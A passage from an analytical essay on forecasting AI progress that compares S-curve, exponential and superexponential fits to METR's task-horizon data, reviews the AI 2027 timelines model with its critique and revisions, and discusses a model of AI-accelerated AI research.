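METR's estimates soon passed the S-curve's ceiling. Its January 2026 table already put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours. That figure comes from METR's newer tasks, which raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The same adjustment would raise the S-curve's ceiling to between 4.7 and 7.1 hours, so Opus 4.5 was at or near it. Within weeks of the paper, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, though the confidence interval starts at 5 hours, which is within the ceiling's range. METR then put Claude Mythos Preview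 at 16 hours or more, over twice the top of that range.

These measurements refute the single S-curve as a description of where AI was heading. The curve's inflection point was also suspiciously close to the present, where early S-curve fits tend to put it.

The model with separate base and reasoning terms held up longer, because it agreed with METR's line until July 2026. But it allows little growth after that. At its inflection point, reasoning has reached half its final level, so the reasoning factor can at most double. A seven-month doubling from GPT-5.1 Codex Max's horizon of 2.7 hours gives about 5.6 hours in early July 2026. Doubling that and adjusting for the newer tasks gives a ceiling of around 17 hours, or somewhat more if base models still had room to improve. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about 40 hours is more than twice as long. The comparison is rough because METR has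 changed its tasks again since January, but growth has not levelled off when the model predicted.

The criticism of METR's evidence still holds, since data up to November 2025 could not rule out an early plateau even though an exponential fit them closely. An S-curve with a later inflection point and a higher ceiling would also fit the longer series. As for the growth in 2026, reasoning training may have had further to go than Ge and colleagues estimated, or AI companies may have made a new breakthrough. The companies publish too little about their methods for outsiders to know which.

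### A curve that reaches infinity

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. In *Timelines Forecast*, one of several technical supplements published with the story, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". They meant an AI system that does any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human research engineer.

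One of their two models extends METR's 80% horizon, which stood at 15 minutes in March 2025, until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's central estimate of the necessary horizon was 1.5 months of working time. Lifland's was ten years, partly because he expected real projects to give AI systems much less feedback than METR's tasks do. They assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that later doublings would take equally long, 45% that each would take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

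The table shows what the 10% reduction does.

| 80% horizon | Doublings | Months, equal doublings | Months, each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 9 | 8.6 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 256 hours (1.6 working months) | 10 | 45 | 29.3 |
| 16,384 hours (8 working years) | 16 | 72 | 36.7 |
| Infinite | | never | 45 |

The doubling times 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 and so on never add up to more than 45 months, however many of them there are. The horizon after t months is

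h = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

which becomes infinite at the end of 2028. This is superexponential growth of the same general kind as a hyperbola, and like Stine's extension of the speed curve it has a date built into it. METR had tried a hyperbola on its original data and found that an exponential fitted substantially better.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave several reasons for expecting growth of this kind. METR had found a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025, half the long-run figure. For people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks also seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. In a footnote, they added that superhuman AI might have an infinite horizon because it could do a task of any length, though they were unsure whether METR's definition allowed this. In another footnote, they argued that companies had begun to release models sooner after training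 them, but they later withdrew this argument as mistaken.

### Six curves through the same points

In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the code behind the forecast in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He pointed out that the time until the horizon becomes infinite is the first doubling time divided by the percentage reduction in each successive doubling time, so today's horizon has no effect on it. An AI system with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one with a horizon of 15 minutes.

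The date depends heavily on the 10% reduction, for which the forecast included little justification and no margin of error. With a 5% reduction, the curve reaches infinity in September 2032, and with 15%, in September 2027.

He also questioned whether doubling the length of tasks a model can do gets easier as the tasks get longer. If each doubling takes 10% less effort than the last, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks is about 37% easier than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. He thought the opposite was more likely for language models, because they learn from examples and the internet has many more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones. There is little direct evidence on METR's tasks, and it is mixed. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then rises steadily, so doublings became harder again after an easy stretch.

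To show that the same data could support very different forecasts, titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The curves fit almost equally well, but one gives an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves that someone could defend by arguing that certain data points matter more than others, and worked out when each would reach the two horizons required for a superhuman coder.

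| Assumption | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* curve, with faster research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gently superexponential | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 10 hours | never | never |

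He endorsed none of them. The two fastest had clearly failed by late 2026, since even the 50% horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra was only about 40 hours. The slower ones remain possible. The S-curve is still possible because its ceiling applies to the 80% horizon, which was about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The *AI 2027* curve in the second row rises faster than the basic formula because the full model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research. The model applied this assumption to every scenario, so even its "exponential" scenario grew faster than an exponential. titotal ran the calculation backwards and found that it implied AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped up one part of that progress, the improvement of algorithms, by 3 to 30%.

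### The reply and the revised dates

The forecasters answered in December 2025 with *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They traced the implausible speed-up to a programming error. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code had AI multiplying the speed of algorithmic progress by about 3 instead of the intended 1.9. Fixing this error delayed Lifland's median date by nine months. This and other corrections, some of which he had made in May, moved the date from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each.

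They kept the superexponential curve and said they should have given it a probability of more than 45%. Their main argument is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because there would be no length at which it started to fail. If anyone can build such a system with finite computing power and research, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point. They add that long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, so an AI system that learned these skills would improve at many long tasks at once.

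The argument from infinity is sound if such a system is possible, but it does not show when the bend begins. Growth could stay exponential until the horizon reaches months or years. Lifland's intuition was that the effect becomes substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months, mostly beyond the range METR has measured. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without checking what his answers implied, he concluded that the formula bends too early.

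The forecasters had a better answer to the nanosecond example, which was that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. Anyone who starts the curve from a much shorter horizon should therefore also start with a longer doubling time. This makes the curve more coherent, but it also makes the date when the curve reaches infinity depend on how far along it AI is today, which the forecasters have to judge from a few noisy doublings.

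Later data fit more than one curve. The 50% horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or 5.3 doublings in 18 months. The basic formula, without any speed-up from AI research, predicts that this many doublings would take 19 months, while a constant doubling time of 4.5 months predicts 24. But a plain exponential with a doubling time of 3.4 months fits as well as the formula.

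The two curves differ in whether the later doublings were shorter. Claude Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, came out almost exactly halfway through the period. The doubling time was 3.7 months before its release and 3.2 months after, which suggests a slight acceleration. But if its true horizon was 729 minutes, the top of its confidence interval, the doubling time rose from 2.5 months to 5.4.

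The forecasters have kept revising their dates. In early 2026 they judged that the story's measurable predictions for 2025 had come true at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By then they had replaced the 2025 model with one that forecasts a slightly different milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. One reason was the switch to METR's newer tasks. By August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), their dates had moved slightly earlier again.

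Corrections to the 2025 model delayed Lifland's date by more than two years, and three months of new evidence then brought Kokotajlo's forward by more than a year. These changes indicate the uncertainty better than any single median does.

### Who has to explain what

Scott Alexander, who wrote the text of *AI 2027*, is impatient with people who answer such forecasts by saying that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. He agrees that it does, but in his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay he objects that people keep expecting the levelling-off to begin just when they happen to be looking. His leading example is the work of Ge and colleagues. He also cites United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly predicted that the fall would slow when it did not.

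Alexander concludes that anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level has to explain why. They can offer a model of what will stop it, including projections for data centres and better algorithms. If they have none, he thinks they should default to the Lindy rule.

This is a fair demand of someone who predicts a plateau at a particular level, but less fair of Ge and colleagues, who mainly argued that the data did not rule out a plateau. However, they also wrote that their results supported a plateau in the near future, and that claim has not matched later data well.

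The same demand applies to people who predict that the trend will continue. An exponential forecast of month-long tasks by 2027 depends on money, chips and new methods continuing to arrive at the necessary rate. An engineer who extended the airspeed record in 1965 would have had to name the next engine and someone willing to pay for it. Lifland and Jurkovic met part of this demand. In their second model, which adds separate estimates for the skills that METR's tasks don't cover, they assume that growth in computing power halves from 2029 and that growth in the number of researchers slows from about 2028. They acknowledge that many of their other inputs were guesses.

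The Lindy rule can't replace such a model, because it provides no way to choose which curve is the trend. If AI progress sped up in 2024, as METR's doubling times suggest, the present trend was two years old when Alexander wrote, and the rule gives a 50% chance that it would end within two years, rather than his 22%.

A forecaster can do better by asking what drives the growth in time horizons. In the paper that estimates how quickly AI could take over AI research, Tadepalli uses an earlier finding that better algorithms account for 46% of this growth and increases in computing power for the rest. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time, which has been 131 days since 2023, would lengthen to about 285 days. The horizon would still more than double every year. This estimate may be too optimistic, because researchers also need computing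 power to find better algorithms. Even so, anyone who predicts a plateau has to explain why algorithms would stop improving too.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Identifying a cause would strengthen the case for an upward bend, and the obvious candidate is AI itself. If better AI speeds up AI research, that research produces better AI sooner, and growth could accelerate without more computers or researchers.

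There is little direct evidence of the size of this effect. For the reply to titotal, six people, including Lifland and Kokotajlo, estimated how much AI assistance was speeding up algorithmic progress at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their combined estimate was 9%. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make such progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic expected 5.5 times. All these figures are judgments. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. But the company's own models made the ratings, and the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much faster the work goes.

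But ideas also get harder to find, as they did in chipmaking, and this slows progress. AI researchers have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicate text from training data. Feedback produces lasting acceleration only if it outpaces this growing difficulty.

Tadepalli's model treats AI research as a large set of tasks and asks whether two kinds of progress are fast enough:

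- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If it rises too slowly, the tasks left to people hold up everything else, however cheap the automated ones become.
- Efficiency is how much work AI gets done on a given computer. If it rises too slowly, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks, and each task gets less attention.

For each, he calculates a return on research, and both returns have to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. The return for efficiency is its yearly growth rate divided by that of research staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.51-fold a year and staff about 2.36-fold, so

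efficiency return = ln 2.51 / ln 2.36 ≈ 1.07

Each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of two needed to produce the next doubling. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the data are consistent with progress either slowing down or continually accelerating.

The return for capability is much higher, at 3.45, and its calculation uses the time horizon. From the lengths of 96 of METR's tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. This estimate is generous because it treats METR's tasks as a fair sample of AI research and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon, although the horizon is the task length at which AI succeeds only 50% of the time.

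Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of runaway progress, because he chose the inputs to cover the range of published estimates. Progress shows lasting acceleration in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth in efficiency, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that growth differ by a factor of ten.

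The curves that forecasters have drawn through METR's data imply different growth rates for the time horizon. In Tadepalli's model, learning the exact rate would remove almost none of the uncertainty about whether feedback can sustain an acceleration in AI progress. The model leaves out the computing power that companies need to train new models and run experiments. A shortage of computing power for either purpose could prevent the acceleration even if both of Tadepalli's conditions hold.
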